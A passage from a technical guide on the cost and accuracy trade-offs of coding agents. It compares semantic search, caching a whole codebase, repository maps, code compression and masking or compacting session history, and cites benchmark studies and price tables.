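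The effect on real users was much smaller. With semantic search, users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code, or 2.6% more in codebases of at least 1,000 files. Dissatisfied follow-up requests rose by 2.2% when the agent didn't have it. According to notes that AI Engineer published on a 2026 conference talk, these averages include many requests that need no search, so the gain on the others could be larger. The notes also give the economic argument for an index, which is that it discovers the code once, while agents without one repeat that work in every session.

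Cursor trained its embedding model on records of its own agents' searches, so an off-the-shelf one may do worse. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports a smaller gain from the same kind of tool, with tasks taking 2% less time and no change in quality.

Building an index also takes time. Stribling's *Securely indexing large codebases* says that a simple approach could take hours on a repository with tens of thousands of files, and that Cursor's semantic search isn't available until 80% of the indexing is done. Once the index is built, the program has to re-embed only the chunks that change.

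### What happens when an agent gets retrieved code in advance

A developer might hope that retrieved code pays for itself by sparing the agent some searching. Yang and colleagues, whose rule for rebuilding a prefix appeared earlier, tested this as part of more than 20,000 runs with seven open models. The tasks came from SWE-bench, its Verified subset and Loc-Bench, a benchmark about finding the code to change. They calculated the cost of a run, in units of one fresh input token, as

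fresh input + r × cached input + 4 × output

In the main experiments, an embedding model ranked the project's functions by similarity to the bug report. The agent began with a package of about 14,000 tokens, which contained the top three functions in full, the locations of seven more, and up to 1,000 lines of related code from a code graph. A short list of locations replaced the package when the agent made its first edit or reached its eighth turn.

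With the package, agents ran 18% to 34% fewer commands to read or search files. Random code of the same length had no such effect, so the reduction came from the relevance of the code, not the length of the prompt. The runs still cost 33% to 42% more at r = 0.1, because every call added another charge for the package. Leaving it in the prompt to the end raised costs by 80% to 127%.

Giving the agent the package of code did not measurably improve its fixes. On 217 tasks that the researchers hadn't used before, the resolution rate changed by 0.0 points, and they could rule out a change of more than five points. When they told the agent exactly where to edit, the rate rose by 5.8 points, which may still be chance. An agent without the package never opened 80% of the code in it and found another 7% within three commands, so only about 12% of the package saved the agent a longer search.

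Two cheaper uses of retrieval did better:

- The top three functions alone, about 1,200 tokens, gave a third to a half of the reduction in searching. Costs ranged from 12% lower to 5% higher than with no retrieved code.
- On Loc-Bench, the researchers let the agent name the places to change and then added the retrieval ranking to the end of its list. Accuracy within the first ten functions rose from 38.6% to 53.8% for the main model, and by 14 to 20 points across three models, with no extra tokens for the agent.

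The second result is relevant to questions such as "what else might this change affect?", where a longer list of candidates is useful. It doesn't show that the agent would fix more bugs.

The study's results may not fully apply to commercial models. Yang and colleagues ran open models on their own servers, five of the seven from the Qwen family, with reasoning turned off where possible. Their formula leaves out cache-write surcharges and cache expiry. A surcharge would probably make the package look worse, because adding or replacing it writes new text to the cache.

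In the earlier cost comparison, loading the whole 300,000-token codebase had to save an agent about 90 calls per session to pay for itself. On SWE-bench Verified, the package saved 6.6 read and search commands per task, or 32%, so agents ran only about 21 without it. Eliminating all of them would still fall far short of 90. For repairs in a codebase of that size, loading everything is therefore justified only if it produces better code.

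### Direct comparisons with the whole codebase

Few researchers have compared putting a whole repository in the prompt with using search on the same tasks. The main published comparisons use models from 2024 and early 2025, and none uses a current-generation model with a million-token context window.

The most thorough study is *Putting It All into Context*, by Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025). They argue that an agent needs to explore only when it can't see everything, and a repository is fully available from the start. Fixed sequences of search and repair steps also let an early mistake spoil the later steps. So they put the repository and the bug report in one prompt, asked the model to restate the relevant code and reason step by step, and had it write the patch without any tools. They compared this approach with Agentless, which runs a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and checking,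 and CodeAct, an ordinary agent loop. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each solved.

| Model | Whole repository, no tools | Agentless | CodeAct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 45.2% | 58.0% |

With the same Gemini model, the long prompt did better both times, but the comparison favored it. Jiang and colleagues sampled eight patches per task and selected one, while CodeAct had a single attempt. The other two systems also used prompts and tools tuned for different models, and Agentless solved only 11% of tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro before the researchers adapted it. The best result in the table came from a stronger coding model in an agent loop. Jiang and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro read the repository and pick six files for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to edit, and this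 combination solved 48.6% of tasks.

The prompt often didn't contain the whole repository. The repository fit into Gemini 1.5 Pro's two-million-token window in only 21% of tasks. Removing tests, comments and files in other languages raised this to 85%. For the rest, the model ranked files using the directory tree and the bug report, and the program added them in that order until the window was full. With this method, the prompt included the files that needed editing in 98.8% of tasks.

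That ranking is a problem for caching because it orders the files differently for every bug report. The order may also affect accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32 of 100 tasks with the target files at the front of a million-token prompt, 28 with them placed randomly and 26 with them at the end, though these gaps are small enough to be chance. A cached codebase needs a fixed order, so its results should be closer to those with random placement.

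The long prompt cost $2.60 per task, compared with $0.25 for Agentless and $0.87 for CodeAct. Jiang and colleagues estimate that caching would cut the long prompt's cost to about $0.73, but they acknowledge that each SWE-bench task uses a slightly different version of the code, which limits cache reuse. That limit doesn't apply to a team that works on one version all morning.

*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) is more pessimistic. The models it tested failed when they had to fix bugs from a long prompt in a single answer, even when the prompt included the right files, and the paper concludes that models at the time weren't capable enough for this.

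The evidence on answering questions about code is thinner. In *CoReQA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 answer 44 questions about repositories small enough to fit in its context window. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| What the model got | Accuracy | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question only | 5.81 | 4.86 |
| Excerpts found by keyword | 5.86 | 5.16 |
| The whole repository | 5.94 | 5.45 |

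Answers based on the whole repository scored higher, mainly on completeness, where seeing all the code should help most. But repeated grades for the same answer typically varied by about half a point. The model also scored 5.81 on accuracy without seeing any code, probably because it remembered a lot about these popular projects, so the test is weak evidence about private ones.

Tao and colleagues' survey cites a 2025 study by Peng and colleagues in which long prompts matched or beat retrieval on small, well-organized repositories, but retrieval did better on larger, more complex ones.

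### When a cached codebase is cheaper than searching

The cost comparison depends heavily on whether a developer is asking questions or making changes. A repair takes dozens of calls, and the model rereads the whole codebase on each one, while a question may take only one call if all the code is already in the prompt.

Suppose someone asks Opus 5.5 a series of separate questions. With agent search, each question takes 12 calls, close to the average number of retrieval steps across the four models in *CONTEXTBENCH*. As in the earlier test session, each call adds 1,300 tokens, of which the model writes 300, and 6,000 tokens of instructions are already in the cache. Each question costs about $0.172. With the code cached, the model answers in one call with 1,000 tokens of output. This costs $0.021 including the instructions, plus $0.20 per million tokens of code read from the cache. Storing the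 code the first time costs $4.80 more per million tokens than reading it from the cache.

If C is the size of the codebase in millions of tokens, the cached codebase is cheaper once the number of questions exceeds

4.80C / (0.151 − 0.20C)

| Codebase | Questions needed within one cache lifetime |
| --- | --- |
| 50,000 tokens | 2 |
| 150,000 tokens | 6 |
| 300,000 tokens | 16 |
| 500,000 tokens | 48 |
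| 750,000 tokens | thousands |

Above about 755,000 tokens, reading the cached code for one question costs more than searching for the answer. For a 150,000-token codebase, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also need about six questions to break even, because their higher output and cache-write prices raise the cost of both methods.

How soon caching pays off depends heavily on how many search calls the agent makes per question. If it finds an answer in 6 calls, about GPT-5's average in ContextBench, caching the 150,000-token codebase pays off after 27 questions. At 22 calls, the average for the open-weight model Devstral 2, it pays off after only 3. A team can find its own average in its session logs. The formula assumes that both methods answer equally well, so a team should check that before choosing on price.

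### The choice by size, use and kind of question

The choice depends on how often the code changes as well as on cost. If several people and agents change the same code all day, agent search is the simplest way to avoid the outdated text that builds up in a cached codebase or an index.

| Situation | What to try first |
| --- | --- |
| Under 50,000 tokens | The whole codebase. Compared with a 20,000-token selection, it adds about $0.38 to a 40-call session on Opus 5.5 |
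| 50,000 to 250,000 tokens, many questions in one sitting about how the parts fit together | The whole codebase, cached |
| Same size, a fix that starts from an error message or a function name | Agent search |
| 250,000 to 750,000 tokens | Agent search, unless the team's own test shows a clear gain from the full code |
| Over 750,000 tokens | Agent search with a keyword or embedding index |
| Users who don't know the names in the code | Embeddings and keywords together, or keywords with names guessed by a model |
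| "What calls this function?" | A language server or code graph |

The 250,000-token boundary is a judgment. In the accuracy studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro's repairs and free-form answers mostly got worse somewhere beyond 256,000 tokens, and OpenAI's long-prompt surcharge starts at 272,000.

#### A codebase of 150,000 tokens

This is about 15,000 lines, perhaps one web service with its main libraries. It fits in the context window of every top model and leaves enough room for the session history without reaching OpenAI's surcharge threshold.

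The cached codebase suits a new team member who spends an hour asking how the service handles retries, where it checks permissions and why two modules write to the same table. The answers depend on several files, and a search can miss one without warning. Six questions are enough to cover the cost, or ten with Anthropic's 1-hour cache lifetime.

A 40-call bug fix costs $2.68 with the whole codebase and $1.02 with a 20,000-token selection. Starting from the selection, the agent could make almost 50 more calls before the session cost as much, and agents rarely search that long. But the difference is only $1.66, so for a developer whose time costs $60 an hour, the full codebase is worth the extra money if it saves two minutes of correcting a bad patch. Current evidence doesn't show whether it does, so this is a good codebase for the two-condition test.

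#### A codebase of 5 million tokens

A codebase of about 500,000 lines is nearly five times the size of GPT-6.2 Astra's context window, so it doesn't fit in one prompt. If its files average 200 lines, it has about 2,500 files, well above the size at which Cursor saw a larger benefit from semantic search.

Agent search is a good starting point because it needs no preparation. An embedding index is worth adding if many people ask about parts of the codebase they don't know, and Xue and colleagues' results suggest combining it with keyword search. For a team without an index, having a model guess likely names before it searches is an inexpensive first step. This takes a model call each time, however, so an index is the better choice if searches are frequent.

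A cached prompt can still help with one part of such a codebase. If a team works mainly on a 150,000-token service, it can cache that service for design questions and let the agent search the rest of the code. The prompt should include a note that the other code exists and where it is, because the service may look complete on its own and the model may otherwise overlook code elsewhere that calls it.

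## Replacing code or session history with a summary

A summary can replace most of a codebase or the earlier part of a long session. A summary of the code sits at the front of the prompt, where the server can reuse it on every call. Summarizing the session replaces text that the server has already cached, so the server has to process everything after the summary again.

### Maps and instruction files

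A repository map lists a project's files, classes and functions, usually with parameters but without the code inside them. An instruction file for the agent, such as `AGENTS.md`, covers how to run the tests, which conventions to follow and which directories matter.

Both are cheap. Over 40 requests to Opus 5.5, a 10,000-token map costs $0.13, compared with $3.84 for the 300,000-token codebase. A map also goes out of date more slowly than a copy of the code, because editing the body of a function doesn't change its name or parameters.

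An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that names and line numbers can guide an agent as well as code does. They took 71 runs in which the agent's first command had missed the right file, and continued each one five times from that point with different information added. With nothing added, 57% of the next commands named a file that the real fix changed. The figure was 74% with the locations of three likely functions added, and 75% with their full code. However, a retrieval program had picked the three functions to suit each bug report, whereas a general map lists everything and leaves the model to choose.

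An instruction file of 2,000 tokens costs less than 3 cents over the same 40 requests, so it pays for itself if it saves the agent about two calls. The greater risk is that the agent follows an outdated rule, as in the earlier example of floating-point money. It is hard to measure whether the file improves the agent's fixes, because a small test will usually miss a modest gain. Old instructions are worth pruning in any case, as Cursor found with its system prompt.

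### Notes from earlier sessions

In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short note about an earlier bug fix helps an agent with a related bug. They had Claude Code attempt 1,100 bug fixes and kept a record of each attempt. Then they gave five agents 376 new tasks that GitHub discussions link to the earlier ones. In one condition, the agent also received the closing summary of the relevant earlier attempt, about 217 tokens long.

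| Model | Solved, without / with note | Tool calls | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7% / 23.4% | 44.7 / 36.2 | $0.67 / $0.55 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.6% / 23.9% | 28.9 / 27.4 | $0.31 / $0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 16.2% / 21.5% | 52.1 / 44.0 | $0.33 / $0.18 |
| GLM-5 | 18.4% / 19.4% | 45.3 / 41.4 | $0.58 / $0.48 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 19.7% / 22.1% | 53.2 / 45.7 | $0.65 / $0.46 |

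All five agents solved more tasks at lower cost. Qwen3.5-plus solved 20 more, but GPT-5.3 Codex solved five more and GLM-5 four more, and gains that small could be due to chance.

The test also favored the notes because the researchers chose the right one for each task. They report that unfiltered or wrongly selected records gave limited benefits or did harm. In at least 113 of the 376 tasks, the same pull request had fixed both the earlier bug and the new one, so the note could describe almost exactly the change the agent had to make. Notes from ordinary past sessions would probably help less, but they are still worth trying if a developer attaches the relevant one by hand, because 217 tokens cost almost nothing.

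### Compressed code

Another approach is to keep real code but cut out the parts that seem irrelevant to the question. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *LongCodeZip*, describe a program that does this in four steps:

1. It splits the code into functions and classes.
2. A language model measures how much each piece helps it predict the wording of the question. A configuration class can rank high this way even if it shares no words with the question.
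3. The program keeps the highest-ranked pieces within a token budget and replaces the others with placeholders.
4. It divides the remaining functions into blocks and keeps the combination of blocks that scores highest within the final budget.

The table shows how often models completed a line of Python exactly, on 500 examples with about 9,300 tokens of code each.

| Model | All the code | Compressed code | No code | Compression |
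| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 34.4% | 35.4% | 13.2% | 5.3× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 31.8% | 32.4% | 9.6% | 4.3× |
| Seed-Coder 8B | 40.2% | 37.4% | 13.6% | 5.6× |
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 38.8% | 14.0% | 4.3× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.2% | 40.2% | 14.2% | 4.3× |

The paper's abstract describes this as compression without loss of performance, which is nearly right, although three of the five models lost between 1 and 2.8 points. Compression methods designed for ordinary prose did much worse. One of them, LLMLingua-2, deletes individual tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found and reproduced a described function 90% of the time when it had all the code, but only 3% of the time after LLMLingua-2 had compressed it.

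Compression that depends on the question works badly with caching, because each question produces a different text. If a developer asks Opus 5.5 a series of separate questions about the 300,000-token codebase, compressing it to a fifth of its size leaves 60,000 tokens of new input, which cost $0.24 per question. Reading the whole codebase from the cache costs $0.06. The compressed prompt is cheaper only if it is more than 20 times smaller than the original, and the compressing model still has to read the code for each question. In a 40-call session on a single problem, however, the server can cache the compressed code after the first call, and the code then costs $0.77 for the whole session instead of $3.84.

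Compressed code is also a poor basis for edits. In one experiment from *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one attempt at each of 40 bugs in Go projects, using an edit format that requires quoting the old lines exactly. Compressing the code cut the cost by 59%, but only 15 of the 40 patches matched the files, compared with 27 with uncompressed code. On 29 of the tasks, the researchers then added the exact text around the relevant code. The share of patches that matched rose from 31% to 83% with compressed code and from 76% to 90% with the full text. Even so, the model fixed only two bugs with compressed code and five with the full text. An agent that can reopen a file before editing it largely avoids the quoting problem.

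### What it costs to remove old history

Most of a long session is old tool output. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that it made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. Masking replaces old outputs with short placeholders and keeps the agent's reasoning and commands. Compaction replaces the earlier history with a model-written summary.

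Either one changes the prompt partway through, so the rule for rebuilding a prefix applies. With R requests still to come, removing B tokens that have S tokens after them saves money when

R > (w − r)/r × S/B

The next table varies the prices in the earlier example from Yang and colleagues, which deletes 1,000 tokens with 5,000 after them. The w = 1 column leaves out the write surcharge, as their rule does.

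| Read price r | w = 1 | w = 1.25 | w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 45 requests | 58 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 95 | 120 | 195 |
| 0.025 | 195 | 245 | 395 |

Removing text saves a developer less as cache reads get cheaper. At Fable 5.2's read price of 0.025, the deletion pays for itself after 245 requests, nearly six times as many as in the median session.

Masking the history doesn't affect a cached codebase at the front of the prompt, because S includes only what comes after the change. But masking can't save much either, because reading the history from the cache costs only $0.19 of the $4.60 total in the 40-request session with the whole codebase. Removing all of the history, even at no cost, would cut the bill by 4%.

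The cost of masking depends most on how often the program does it. A common rule is to keep the latest ten outputs and mask the rest. In the example session, each call adds 1,300 tokens, of which 1,000 are tool output. From the twelfth request on, the program masks one more output with each request, so the server writes the 13,000 tokens after it to the cache instead of the usual 1,300. Alternatively, the program can wait until twenty outputs have accumulated and then mask the oldest ten together. The table gives the cost of instructions and history on Opus 5.5, assuming that the agent takes the same steps in each case.

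| Rule | 40 requests | 100 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove nothing | $0.52 | $2.05 |
| Mask all but the latest ten on every call | $2.06 | $6.25 |
| Mask ten whenever twenty have accumulated | $0.60 | $1.89 |

Each batch of ten pays for itself after about 35 more requests, so batching loses a little money in a 40-call session and saves a little in a 100-call session.

### How agents respond to a shorter history

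The arithmetic above assumes the agent's actions stay the same. Yang and colleagues also measured what happens when the agent can change its actions in response, using three open-weight models on 201 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each cell in the table gives the change in cost when cached tokens are priced at a tenth of the normal rate, followed by the change with no cache discount.

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
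| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask all but the latest ten | +116% / −19% | +87% / −25% | +76% / −24% |
| Mask in batches of ten | +5% / −22% | +12% / −4% | −14% / −33% |
| Mask only when the rule predicts a saving | +3% / −26% | +2% / −21% | +7% / −21% |
| Compaction | +22% / −14% | +28% / +3% | −19% / −53% |
| Extra model calls that trim old outputs | +36% / +4% | +31% / +7% | +29% / +2% |

Both figures in a cell come from the same runs, so the changes in sign are due to price alone. Across all experiments, the researchers tried 33 combinations of method, model and agent program. None was consistently cheaper than leaving the history alone across the range of current Anthropic and OpenAI prices.

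Masking didn't measurably change how many bugs the first two models fixed. Compaction cost less for Qwen3.8-27B at both prices, but its resolution rate fell by 7.8 points. A session can be cheap because the agent gave up too early or lost track of what it needed, so the saving is hard to interpret without the resolution rate.

To separate the cost of breaking the cache from the effect of masking on the agent's behavior, the researchers replayed the same steps from the unmasked runs while masking the history. With SWE-agent, replayed runs that masked in batches or followed the rule were 14% to 22% cheaper. But in live runs with the rule, the agent took 116 steps instead of 92, and the cost rose by 9.6%. In another agent program, agents spent most of the extra steps rereading files and repeating searches. Only 12% of the tokens in tool outputs were provably out of date, so a program can safely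 remove few of them.

Longer runs can reverse this result. GLM-4.7-Flash took 171 steps on average, so each removal could recover its cost over many later requests. Masking by the rule cut its costs by 13% and raised its resolution rate by 7.8 points, because fewer runs hit the context window limit.

#### An earlier study that favored masking

Lindenbauer and colleagues found much larger savings on SWE-bench Verified, using the same rule of keeping the latest ten outputs. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost.

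| Model | Nothing removed | Masking | Compaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

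Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five setups, and compaction did no better despite being more complicated. Compaction also lengthened some runs. Qwen3-Coder took 13% more turns with compaction than with masking, possibly because a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. The resolution rate clearly fell in the last setup, by 4 percentage points with masking and 9 with compaction.

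The two studies used different models and agent programs, so the price of cached tokens may not explain the whole gap. But the later study tested this masking rule directly and found that it saves money only when cached tokens cost more than about half the normal price. At current Anthropic and OpenAI prices, the rule is unlikely to halve developers' bills.

The best window size depends on the agent. In OpenHands, another open-source agent, keeping ten outputs made results much worse, and the researchers had to keep 58. OpenHands leaves failed attempts in the history, so ten outputs cover less useful work.

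#### Shortening outputs as they arrive

A program can avoid breaking the cache by shortening each tool output before it first enters the prompt. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* tested this in Claude Code on 103 tasks, with about 700 runs per version:

- A light filter that rewrites the output of common commands reduced the cost by 2.7%.
- An aggressive version of the filter cut tool-output tokens by 38.4% and raised the cost by 6.8%.
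- A proxy that edits requests on their way to the provider raised the cost by 48.4%.

All versions solved 96% to 98% of the tasks. The tasks were short, about 4.5 turns each. The system prompt and tool definitions accounted for 75% of the bill and tool outputs for only 3.3%, so even deleting every tool output would have saved little. Tool outputs would make up more of the cost in longer sessions, but a separate test of long sessions also found no consistent saving.

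The aggressive filter also caused a wrong line count without raising an error. It had replaced search results with a ranked summary, which the agent then passed to a command that counts lines. The researchers fixed this by turning the filter off whenever another program reads the output.

### Removing finished work

*TokenPilot* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger savings of 56% to 87%, with cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price. The tasks were mostly office and research work, with some coding, and the agent used GPT-5.4-mini.

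TokenPilot replaces changing values near the top of the prompt, such as timestamps, with fixed placeholders. It trims long tool outputs as they arrive and keeps the full versions where the agent can fetch them. Every few turns, a small model checks which earlier tasks are finished and no longer useful, and the program removes them all at once.

On one benchmark that ran many tasks one after another in a single session, these changes cut the total cost from $7.24 to $2.79. Stable placeholders and trimmed outputs, which left the cached history unchanged, brought it down to $4.22, about two thirds of the total saving. Removing finished tasks saved another $1.43.

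These conditions suit removal unusually well because an old task is a large block, hardly any of it matters to the next task, and many requests follow. A single bug fix has no such boundary between tasks, and the agent may need the first file it read when it writes the last test.

When the agent could not recover the full outputs, the score in separate sessions fell from 80.9 to 77.1, and the cost rose from $2.87 to $4.03 because the agent kept retrying. TokenPilot's effect on coding is unclear. Its coding score was 4 points above the unmodified agent's in continuous sessions but 13 points below it in separate ones.

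For someone who works on several unrelated bugs in a day, the simplest version of this is to start a new session for each bug. Each session reads the same cached codebase without the old history.

### What a cheap full history can miss

Keeping everything in the prompt doesn't guarantee the model will use it. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested an agent on a chain of files, each containing a number and the name of the next file. The agent had to report the sum of all the numbers.

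With 60 files, keeping the full history in the cache cost $0.37 per run, and one run in three gave the right sum. The alternative was a curated state, a short block of facts and running totals that a program extracted from the agent's log, together with the last five steps. It cost $0.66 and succeeded in all three runs. Per successful run, the full history cost $1.12 and was therefore the more expensive option. Three runs are very few, but the difference was clear with 120 files and 30 runs each:

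| What the agent had | Correct | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full history, not cached | 8 of 30 | $7.13 |
| Curated state, cached | 30 of 30 | $1.59 |
| Full history with running notes, cached | 30 of 30 | $0.97 |

A single added instruction told the agent to record its progress in notes at each step. The notes were as reliable as the curated state and cheaper, because they only add text to the end of the prompt and leave the cached part unchanged. They also adapted better when the task changed to alternately adding and subtracting numbers. The program's totals were then useless, but an agent keeping its own notes was right in 9 of 10 runs with 120 files.

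Compaction did badly on the original task. With summaries capped at about 400 words, none of the six runs with 30 or 60 files succeeded. Without the cap, four of five runs with 60 files succeeded, but only three of ten with 120 files did.

These are artificial sums, and the researchers turned off the model's extended reasoning. The most similar coding tasks require the agent to keep count of many small steps, such as updating 60 callers of a renamed function. As a precaution, the agent can keep a checklist in its replies. At 50 tokens per call, this costs about 4 cents over 40 calls on Opus 5.5.

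### When a summary is worth it

When the context window is full, an agent has to remove something or stop, regardless of the break-even rule. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest masking first and leaving compaction for very long sessions. On 50 tasks, this combination cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than compaction alone, but it cost more with badly chosen settings.

OpenAI's surcharge for prompts over 272,000 tokens creates a second limit. Suppose a GPT-6.2 Astra session contains 200,000 tokens of code and has grown to a total of 280,000 tokens. Masking 40,000 tokens of old outputs cuts it to 240,000, but the server must then rewrite about 34,000 tokens of the remaining history to the cache. Because the lower rate applies to the whole prompt, masking pays for itself on the third request. Without the surcharge, it would take 21 requests.

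Another good time to summarize is just before a long break, because the cache will expire anyway. If a developer returns to an Opus 5.5 session with 200,000 tokens of history after the cache has expired, the next request costs $1.00 for the history alone. Asking for a 2,000-token summary before leaving costs about $0.09, including the cost of writing it to the new prompt. Asking for it after the break costs about $0.85, since the model must first read the whole history at the normal price. The request has to go at the end of the existing session, because a separate summarizing program with its own instructions at the top can't use the cache.

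Compaction won't help much if a whole codebase has made the prompt so long that answers have become worse. After 40 calls, the example session has about 51,000 tokens of history in a prompt of 357,000, so even deleting all the history would shorten the prompt by only 14%. Replacing the code with a map and letting the agent search would shorten it far more.

An outline of the code is enough to answer some questions. Shi and colleagues also cut about 40% of a module's code and had models describe what the module does. A judging model rated the descriptions by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as highly as those based on the full text. Answering a question such as "which service sends the invoices?" may require even less of the code, and reading a 10,000-token outline from the cache costs a fifth of a cent on Opus 5.5. If the answer depends on a particular line of code, the agent can use the outline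 to find the file and open it.
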